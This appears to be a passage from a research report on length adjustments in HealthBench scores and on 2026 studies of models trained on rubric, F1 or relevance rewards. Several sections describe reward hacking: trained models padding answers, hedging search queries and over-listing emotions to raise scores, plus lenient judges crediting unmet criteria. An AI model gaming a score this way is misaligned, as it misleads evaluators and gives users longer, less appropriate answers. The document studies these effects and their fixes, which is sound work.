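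HealthBench Professional uses the same formula for 525 cases. OpenAI selected them from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, *MDIA*, 2026).

### The deduction and the bonus

The adjustment is a straight line:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, and length is the number of characters in the final answer, excluding hidden reasoning. For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, or 1.47 points per 500 characters on the 100-point scale. If the answer above is 3,500 characters long, it loses 0.0000294 × 1,500 = 0.044, and its score drops from 50 to 45.6. An answer with the same rubric score but only 1,500 characters would gain 1.5 points and score 51.5.

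OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information, but warns that developers could also use length to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful.

OpenAI uses a different slope for each version of the test. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that were difficult even for the best models, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that several doctors agreed on. The last column of the table shows how likely a new 500-character paragraph must be to meet a criterion before adding the paragraph raises the expected score. It assumes the criterion is worth 5 of 40 positive points, or 12.5 points on the 100-point scale.

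| Test | Points per 500 characters | Bonus for an empty answer | Chance above which the paragraph pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 | 2% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 | 12% |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 | 24% |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 | 31% |

On HealthBench Professional, even a paragraph with a one-in-eight chance of meeting the criterion is worth adding, so many informed guesses are still worthwhile despite the length adjustment. A paragraph certain to meet the criterion would be worth adding even at 4,200 characters.

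An empty answer that violates no negative criterion has a rubric score of zero, but the length bonus would give it 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard. The 2002 summarization contest had the same problem with its bonus for brevity. No developer would release a model that gives only empty answers, but a very terse model could benefit from the same points.

### Why only the average is clipped

An answer's adjusted score can be negative. For example, a 4,000-character answer with a rubric score of 0.03 ends up at −0.029. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index that combines five medical benchmarks, tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional, running each of the 525 cases eight times per model. It keeps negative scores when it averages each model's 4,200 adjusted scores, and only then restricts the average to the range from 0 to 100.

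If the index instead raised every negative score to zero, an answer already at zero could get longer without losing more points. An answer with a dangerous error could also get the same score as one that is merely useless.

Leaving individual scores alone also makes the average deduction depend only on the average length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, has a raw score of 68.2 on HealthBench Professional, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. Subtracting 1.47 × 1,185 / 500 = 3.5 points gives 64.7, the adjusted score OpenAI published. Very short answers can offset rambling ones, as with any penalty on average length.

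### OpenAI's models before and after the adjustment

The table combines figures for nine models from the GPT-6 Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Lengths are averages in characters.

| Model | Professional: raw | Length | Adjusted | HealthBench: raw | Length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
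| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

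On the original HealthBench, the length adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-6 Astra from sixth to first. By raw score, OpenAI's models seem to have become worse at answering health questions since GPT-5, but by adjusted score they seem to have changed little. Neither pattern deserves much weight, because OpenAI thinks the best models are approaching the limit of what this test can measure. *InclusionMed* dropped the test because it didn't separate models well enough.

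Both scores on HealthBench Professional have clearly improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score is 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5's, with 6.9 points coming from meeting more criteria and the rest from shorter answers. GPT-6 Astra gained another 4.2 points over Sol, almost entirely by meeting more criteria. By contrast, about two-thirds of the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is due to length.

On HealthBench Hard, the bonus for short answers can decide which model ranks higher. GPT-5 has a raw score of 41.6 with answers averaging 2,880 characters, and GPT-6 Astra has 34.2 with answers averaging 1,697. After the length adjustment, GPT-5 has 34.7 and Astra has 36.6. Astra's adjusted score includes a 2.4-point bonus for averaging fewer than 2,000 characters. Without the bonus, Astra would still be half a point behind GPT-5.

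### Why is the slope steeper on HealthBench Hard?

A steeper slope makes sense on a test where extra length raises the rubric score more. In a rough check, a line fitted to the published averages for the eight models other than GPT-5.1 rises by about 3.0 points per 500 characters on HealthBench and 4.0 on HealthBench Hard, close to OpenAI's slopes of 2.99 and 3.92.

The close match could be a coincidence. With GPT-5.1 included, the lines rise by only 1.9 and 2.4 points, and the models differ in much more than length. But in both calculations, longer answers go with a larger gain on HealthBench Hard, possibly because the models still miss most of the available points there and an extra paragraph can add more to the score. On HealthBench Consensus they already score around 95, which would explain why its slope is close to zero.

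The same comparison doesn't work for HealthBench Professional, where the newest models score higher with fairly short answers. Estimating a slope there would require comparing long and short answers from the same model.

GPT-5.1 also shows a limitation of the linear penalty. On HealthBench, its answers are about 1,300 characters longer than GPT-5's, but its raw score is only 1.1 points higher. On HealthBench Hard, they are almost 1,200 characters longer and score slightly lower. Extra text seems to add less to the score once an answer is already long, but the formula deducts the same amount for the fifth thousand characters as for the third.

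### Comparing models from different companies

Answer length often differs more between models from different companies. KMed-31B is a medical model that the Korean company NAVER trained from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT. The table compares both with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the models used step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those in OpenAI's system cards. The lengths are estimates calculated from the difference between the raw and adjusted scores.

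| Model | Hard: raw | Adjusted | Length | Professional: raw | Adjusted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 2,800 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 5,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 1,700 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 3,100 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 2,600 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 3,300 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,100 | 50.2 | 43.1 | 4,400 |

KMed-31B has the highest raw score on HealthBench Hard, but after the length adjustment it drops to third place, 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Its medical training raised its raw score 18.9 points above Gemma's, but its adjusted score only 6.8 points above. On HealthBench Professional, where the penalty rises more slowly with length, the gain was 12.3 points before the adjustment and 8.9 after.

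The length adjustment also reverses the order of the two leading models on HealthBench Professional. Claude Opus 5 is 5.6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the raw score and 1.3 points behind on the adjusted one. Claude's answers are about 2,350 characters longer, so it would stay ahead if the penalty were below about 1.2 points per 500 characters, but OpenAI deducts 1.47.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn of possible conflicts of interest when the company that provides a benchmark also sells models. OpenAI chose a slope that puts its own model first, though that doesn't show the slope is wrong. Still, a lead that depends on a difference of 0.3 points per 500 characters is weak evidence that one model is better.

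### A developer sets a length target

MDIA, a system Cruz and Rey-Blanco built at TietAI, is one example of how a developer can respond. It sends each question through a chain of Google's Gemini models. One gathers medical evidence, another picks a suitable specialist model to reason about the case, and a later one writes the answer.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco compared MDIA's scores on HealthBench Professional at different answer lengths. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's adjustment, assuming typical lengths of 1,500, 2,500 and 4,500 characters.

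| Answer length | Rubric score | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 characters | 47 | 48.5 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 68 | 66.5 |
| 4,000–5,000 | 71 | 63.7 |

They then instructed the writing step to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000. The mean length fell 36%, from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

The shortest answers may score low for reasons other than their length. In the worst run, one of the models returned nothing in about 3.8% of cases, and after repeated failures the system gives a brief error message instead of an answer. MDIA's safety check can also make it refuse a request, and refusals tend to be short. Questions that call for short answers may also differ in difficulty from other questions.

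The drop in length seems to have had little effect on the rubric score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, version 1.0.50 scored 67.7, and the reported score after the length target was 65.9, a difference within the margin of error. If these are raw scores and the two mean lengths belong to the same versions, OpenAI's adjustment would change them to 60.7 and 63.5, so the shorter answers would score higher. The later version also changed how the system verifies its answers, so length may not be the only cause.

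MDIA's main result is harder to interpret because it may be a raw score compared with length-adjusted ones. MDIA scored 62.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the grader, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco compare this with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. Their scoring formula has no term for length, but 48.1 is GPT-5.4's adjusted score, and its raw score is 51.9. If MDIA's 62.7 is a raw score, its adjusted score would be about 60.4, and its lead over GPT-5.4 would shrink from 14.6 points to 12.3. Its lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians would shrink from 3.7 points to 1.4, assuming 59.0 is also an adjusted score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco already describe the 3.7-point lead as within the margin of error.

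The shorter answers are probably in part better writing and in part a better fit to the formula. The system removed more than a third of its text and lost at most a couple of rubric points, so much of that text added little to the score. A busy clinician would presumably prefer the shorter answers. Even without a penalty, writing more than 3,000 characters seems to add little to the rubric score.

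However, the adjusted score in MDIA's own results also peaks within the target range, and those results come from the same benchmark that was then used to report the system's improvement. MDIA's prompt contains a target length that suits the penalty well, while OpenAI doesn't describe the penalty in its models' prompts. The target is also the same for most answers, although HealthBench Professional includes both clinical questions and requests for documents, which can need very different lengths. Asking clinicians to choose between long and short versions of the same answers would test the writing more directly, and trying the target on new questions would show how much of the gain is specific to this benchmark.

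## What do models learn when they are trained on a coverage score?

Models trained on a coverage score learn to include more material, even after it stops helping the reader. In two 2026 studies of medical answers, training raised the rubric score, but judges who didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the original model. Two other studies from that year, on emotion labels and search queries, found similar padding in models trained on quite different scores. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame rubrics that rarely penalize anything, others blame adding up points for separate criteria, and lenient judges also contribute.

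### From ROUGE to rubrics

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or a judge scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over many updates, anything that tends to raise the score becomes more common in the model's answers. For example, if medical answers earn an extra point for mentioning an extra symptom, the model mentions more symptoms, whether or not the patient needs to hear about them.

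Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summarizer this way on ROUGE in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). For each news article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words at random from its predictions and another by always choosing the likeliest word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE score and less likely if it had the lower one. ROUGE-1 rose from 38.30 to 41.16, and ROUGE-2 from 14.81 to 15.75.

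Paulus and colleagues warned that a model can raise such a score without its summaries becoming more readable or relevant. They therefore trained a second version that also continued learning to predict each next word of human-written summaries. Its ROUGE-1 was lower, at 39.87, but they report that combining the two kinds of training made summaries more readable. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) instead added rewards for covering important content and for logical consistency. The resulting model scored higher on all four automatic metrics than one trained on ROUGE alone.

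For long answers, models are now often trained on rubric scores, calculated much as in HealthBench. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic formula as a weighted sum of the scores on separate criteria, though some of the methods it reviews combine the scores differently. The model doesn't normally see the rubric while it writes, so it has to learn which criteria rubrics tend to include.

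### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A rising rubric score can mislead in two ways. The judge may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet them all and still be worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to tell these apart.

They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A single judge graded the answers during training, either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it 92% of the time. The panel was not used in training.

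Mahmoud and colleagues measured the training judge's errors by having the panel grade the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The true error rates may be higher, because these figures leave out criteria that only one or two panel members rejected.

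The mistakes were of three kinds, in similar proportions:

- The answer met only part of a criterion with several parts (36%).
- The judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated (35%).
- The answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point (29%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in false credit under the weak judge.

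Under the weak judge, the training score was still rising at the end of training, even though the model's HealthBench score had peaked at 29.3 after 200 steps and fallen to 27.7 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score at step 450 was 31.6.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. During training with the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving at about the point where the panel's score peaked. The panel scored the original medical model's answers at 0.75 out of 1 when the rubric was in the prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics asked for, so much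 of what it had to learn was which items to expect.

To look for gaps in the rubric, a panel of three models compared the medical model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Since the same models made both comparisons, the disagreement comes from what they were asked to look at. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, with changes calculated before rounding.

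| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics did little to discourage longer answers, since 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward including something, and only 8.6% was on criteria about avoiding something, such as errors or invented facts. The share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most. The model met 60.4% of the criteria for them, up from 25.6%, but its safety rating didn't improve.

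The judges rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, not the share of claims that were false. One or two false claims meant a 5, and three or four meant a 3, so an answer with three errors in 30 claims rates lower than one with a single error in 10, although both are 90% accurate. As answers got longer they contained more false claims, but meeting more presence-based criteria had almost no correlation with the share that were false. The fall in the rating therefore doesn't show that the model became more careless, though a reader may well be worse off with three errors than with one.

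These judges also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That preference is reasonable, but it means the judges were not neutral about length. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence-based criteria and length as a correlation. They didn't test the link directly by retraining the model on rubrics with more penalties.

On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's greater weight on avoiding things (22.5%) can't explain the smaller fall, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges never saw them. The model's answers to those questions were also shorter, at 3,444 characters. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8, but with OpenAI's deduction for length it would have risen only from 20.8 to 22.2.

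### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal and gives a different explanation. The research team trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical questions with rubrics from the same collection, and measured two things:

- Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score.
- Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench Consensus, the separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on. They ask, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

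When the reward added up separate criteria, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Average length grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the experiment, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test question was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer not bury the referral in so much text that it distracts the user from seeking care.

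The team saw the incentive before training, when they edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
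| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the key advice lowered the judge's score by no more than a harmless rewording raised it, so the judge barely detected the deletion. If the effects are additive, an answer that dropped its most important recommendation and named one more checklist item would gain about six points. Naming items, which is close to keyword stuffing, raised the reward, and padding with real content raised it three times as much.

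Training's effect on a separate test of appropriateness varied by field. Scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The writing rubrics also rewarded unrequested material, so an incentive to add text doesn't always make answers worse. The team did not establish why writing improved.

Two judge models that saw no rubric both preferred the original model to the trained one in medicine, but they disagreed in science. Counting only the pairs where a judge had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original in 66% of medical pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna chose the original in 90% of such pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%. The trained science model wrote more complete but more repetitive answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given completeness more weight than brevity.

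### Crediting criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces the problem to the sum. When every criterion earns points separately, a model can make up for a missed emergency referral with easy advice about rest and fluids. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency or planning tests. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

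reward = total weight of the fully met groups / total weight of all groups.

Consider an invented rubric for a question about chest pain:

- The emergency group asks the answer to say "call an ambulance" (10 points), list warning signs (5) and advise against driving (5).
- The general group asks it to suggest rest (5), explain possible causes (5) and recommend a follow-up visit (5).

| Answer | Separate criteria | Groups |
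|---|---|---|
| Everything except the ambulance | 25/35 = 0.71 | 15/35 = 0.43 |
| Only the emergency group | 20/35 = 0.57 | 20/35 = 0.57 |

Under the sum, the answer that forgets the ambulance scores higher. Grouping reverses the order.

Grouping also changes how much a single criterion adds to the score during training. When points are simply summed, listing the warning signs always adds 0.14 (5/35). With groups, it adds 20/35 multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the other two emergency criteria. If the model meets each of those 20% of the time, independently, the warning signs add only 0.02 on average. At 90%, they add 0.46. Training therefore rewards the model much more for meeting a criterion when it already tends to meet the others in that group.

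ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which voids the whole group if the answer does something like delay urgent care. The judge reads the description and gives one verdict. In one example, ProRubric turned a 32-criterion rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident into four groups. The first group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, however much else it contains.

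The table compares models trained with different rewards. All of them started from the same original model and used the same training judge.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
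| Same, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria, unchanged but grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric plus the appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. ProRubric with partial credit produced answers almost as long as those from the additive reward, but they scored ten points higher. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so the test doesn't show what would have happened if training had kept answers at their original length.

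Every run that used the judge's reward already had a length penalty, but it began only at 4,096 tokens. The average answer was 11,700 characters long, or about 2,900 tokens at roughly four characters per token, so it was well below the length at which the penalty applied.

Grouping has limits. Points from different groups still add up, so a model can make up for one failed group by completing others. ProRubric's answers were still three times as long as the original model's, and their appropriateness was 17 points lower. Without a rubric, the two judges disagreed on which of the two models was better.

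The strict all-or-nothing rule may not matter much either. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did a single overall score from a judge who read the whole checklist. Under all of these rewards, no criterion earns points alone. Putting all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group gave a similar appropriateness score but lower coverage, probably because the model had less to learn from. For about two-thirds of the questions, all the sampled answers got the same reward, so there was no better answer to reinforce.

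In science, grouping the criteria without changing them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the full method recovered 7.5. The science criteria often require a step in a derivation, and the team thinks that a long list of them overburdens the judge. On ResearchQA, a test of broad research questions, the model trained with ProRubric scored slightly below the one trained with the additive reward (61.1 against 62.9), because it sometimes left out niche methods that the other model listed. Readers may want a long list for such questions.

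### A model that lists more and more emotions

Padding can also appear when the score already includes precision. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video and name the emotions of the person in it, without a fixed list of labels. The reward was an F1 score that merges similar words before counting. It first converts synonyms to a single word, such as "joyful" to "happy", then uses five published diagrams of related emotions to sort the words into broader groups.

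Merging is meant to keep different word choices from lowering the score, but it also means that adding "joyful" and "cheerful" to a list that contains "happy" does not lower precision. Each extra word still has some chance of matching a new group, so the model learned to produce long lists of overlapping emotions.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the reward by a factor that stays at 1 until the list is longer than the reference, then falls. The table shows the factors and resulting scores for a reference of three words.

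| Factor for lists that are too long | 6 words | 12 words | Score, single run | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | not reported |
| log(reference length) / log(list length) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| Reference length / list length | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| 1 / (number of extra words + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 | 67.74 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The strictest one also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two, which performed almost equally over three runs. The logarithmic factor is usually the mildest of the three, but if the reference contains a single word, the logarithm of its word count is zero, so any list of two or more words gets no reward.

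The extra words contributed little to the improvement. An earlier model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84, so most of the improvement remained even with the strictest penalty. Some over-labelling also seems to have remained despite the penalty. On tests of only whether a person sounds positive or negative, the new model did slightly worse than the earlier one, partly because it named more specific emotions where a simple label was enough.

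### Search queries that hedge

The fourth study, *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), comes from TikTok and describes training a model to rewrite what users type into video search, and what went wrong. If someone searches right after watching a video, the model uses that video to guess what they mean.

The reward has a weakness similar to that of recall metrics, though it doesn't measure recall. The search engine's relevance model scores the rewritten query against videos that users clicked on, videos they ignored, and a few random ones. The reward is high when the clicked videos score well and the others don't.

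During a pilot, the reward kept improving while the queries got longer and more of them hit the 30-token limit. Wen and colleagues found two causes. First, the model had learned to add hedging clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. These clauses raised the scores of clicked videos more than those of ignored ones, because the relevance model slightly favors shared words and the clicked videos covered more of the possible meanings. Second, the relevance model received no text past the limit, so exceeding it carried no penalty.

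Their fix multiplies the reward by two factors, one for each cause:

- (25 / length) raised to the power 0.05, for queries of more than 25 tokens.
- 0.98, for queries that the limit cuts off.

These factors are very mild. A query that hits the 30-token limit keeps about 97% of its reward (0.991 × 0.98). Wen and colleagues then trained the model twice on the same week of data, once with the factors and once without, and tested both versions on the following week.

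| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of queries cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The queries became 17% shorter and matched the clicked videos better. The full reward rose slightly, but much of that gain may reflect a smaller penalty. The relevance score, which excludes the penalty, rose by 5%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the hedging hadn't been helping much, even by the search engine's own measure.

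A 3% deduction may have been enough because the model writes 30 versions of each query and learns from the two best and the two worst. When many versions have nearly the same reward, a small penalty can decide which of them count as best. Adding a criterion to a medical rubric is a coarser adjustment, since the judge either grants it or doesn't.

Wen and colleagues noticed the problem only because they tracked length and cut-offs separately from the reward. They now retrain the model weekly and reject a new version if such measures leave their normal range. Over five months they rejected four of 20 versions, three of them for this reason. They would have accepted those three if they had checked only the reward.

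### Weak judges, sums or missing penalties?

Training with a stronger judge reduces the loss of quality substantially. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak training judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell, so judge error can't be the whole explanation. Padding doesn't require judge error either, since the emotion model padded its lists when a fixed formula, rather than a judge, scored each answer.

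Judge error probably also contributed to the results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. On 27.5% of the doctors' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the original model's answers while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. That share rose to about 45% after training. Grouping may work partly because one wrongly credited item rarely completes a group, so such errors raise the score less often. But grouping also requires the judge to check several requirements at once, and the most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting an answer that met only some of the requirements.

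The case against additive scoring is strongest in medicine. Grouping the criteria, without changing them or the training judge, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, so the weights were not the problem. In science, however, grouping alone did little. Additive scoring is also not the only kind of reward that can encourage padding, since the emotion model was trained on an F1 score and the search model on a ratio, and both still padded.

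The lack of a penalty for padding is the explanation that fits the widest range of results. The emotion and search models stopped most of their padding once it was penalized. In medicine, adding one criterion that required the answer to stay on topic and suit the user raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the additive reward, almost as much as grouping the unchanged criteria did. This comparison favors the new criterion, because it measures nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria used in the test. The judge also applied the new criterion unreliably. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's failing verdicts on the original model's answers, it found about half of them unwarranted.

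Grouping and penalties also seem to fix mostly different problems. ProRubric alone gained 10.8 points over the additive reward, and the extra criterion alone gained 8.2. Together they gained 17.1, not far below the sum of 19.0. But the combined method still scored 11 points below the original model on appropriateness.

One control did better without using the rubric as a reward. The team trained the model to imitate example answers from the rubric collection, which raised appropriateness to 66.3 and produced about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. Imitation gave the model no opportunity to discover what else the judge would reward. Each example was the best of six candidates according to its rubric, so the rubrics were good enough for choosing among finished answers. However, the model lost between five and six points on tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

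## What do length penalties cost?

A length penalty takes points off useful text and padding alike. The deduction corrects the score of a long answer that gained only from having more chances to match the rubric, but it makes the score less accurate if the answer gained by telling the reader something important. Many long answers contain both useful text and padding. Raters in the study by Sun and colleagues found longer summaries more informative, and they may well have been right.

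### Two answers with the same length and score

Suppose two medical answers are each 4,000 characters long and score 60 on HealthBench Professional. In both, the first 2,000 characters would score 54 on their own, so the rest adds 6 points.

The rest of the padded answer is general health advice, and a lenient judge credits one sentence of it for a criterion it barely addresses. The rest of the complete answer explains how to lower a drug's dose because the patient has kidney disease, which is part of the rubric.

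| | Padded answer | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60 | 60 |
| Points the second half earned | 6 | 6 |
| Points the second half deserved | 0 | 6 |
| OpenAI's deduction | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Adjusted score | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Deserved score | 54 | 60 |

The deduction is almost exactly right for the padded answer but 5.9 points too large for the complete one. Halving the slope would give both answers about 57, which is three points too high for the padded answer and three too low for the complete one. No slope can score both correctly, because the formula uses only length and raw score, which are the same for both answers. The adjustment also leaves a developer almost no reason to include the dosing advice, which raises the adjusted score by only 0.1 points.

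A length penalty with a single slope can at best be right on average. To choose that slope, a benchmark's designers need to know how much scores rise with length and how much of that rise is undeserved. Researchers have two main ways to estimate the rise, but neither shows how much of it is undeserved.

### Regression on existing answers

Designers can fit a statistical model to answers that systems have already written. The simplest way is to plot each system's average score against its average length and take the slope. But systems differ in much more than length. At TREC RAG 2026, better models tended to write longer answers, so designers who used this slope would mistake some of those models' quality for inflation.

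*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used a more careful regression for AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark with 805 instructions. A judge model estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The win rate also favored longer answers, although it isn't a recall metric, because the judge has no list of expected facts.

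The regression predicts the judge's preference as

probability = logistic(model + instruction + φ × tanh(d)).

The first two terms represent how good the model is and how hard the instruction is. In the third, d is how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, in standard deviations, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length have only slightly more effect than moderate ones. The logistic function converts the sum into a probability.

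Dubois and colleagues remove the length effect by setting d to zero and recalculating the probability. If φ is 1 and two otherwise equal answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer one has a predicted 68% chance of winning, which the correction lowers to 50%. They estimate φ separately for each model, from the variation in its answers, so that a model that is both better and wordier than others doesn't distort the estimate for the rest.

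They tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Concise: win rate | Concise: corrected | Standard: win rate | Standard: corrected | Detailed: win rate | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
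| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without the length correction, one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. With it, the range shrank to 10 points, nearly all of it a loss for the concise version. The correction may be incomplete, or the concise answers may have been worse because they left things out. If they were worse, a stronger correction would have hidden that loss of quality.

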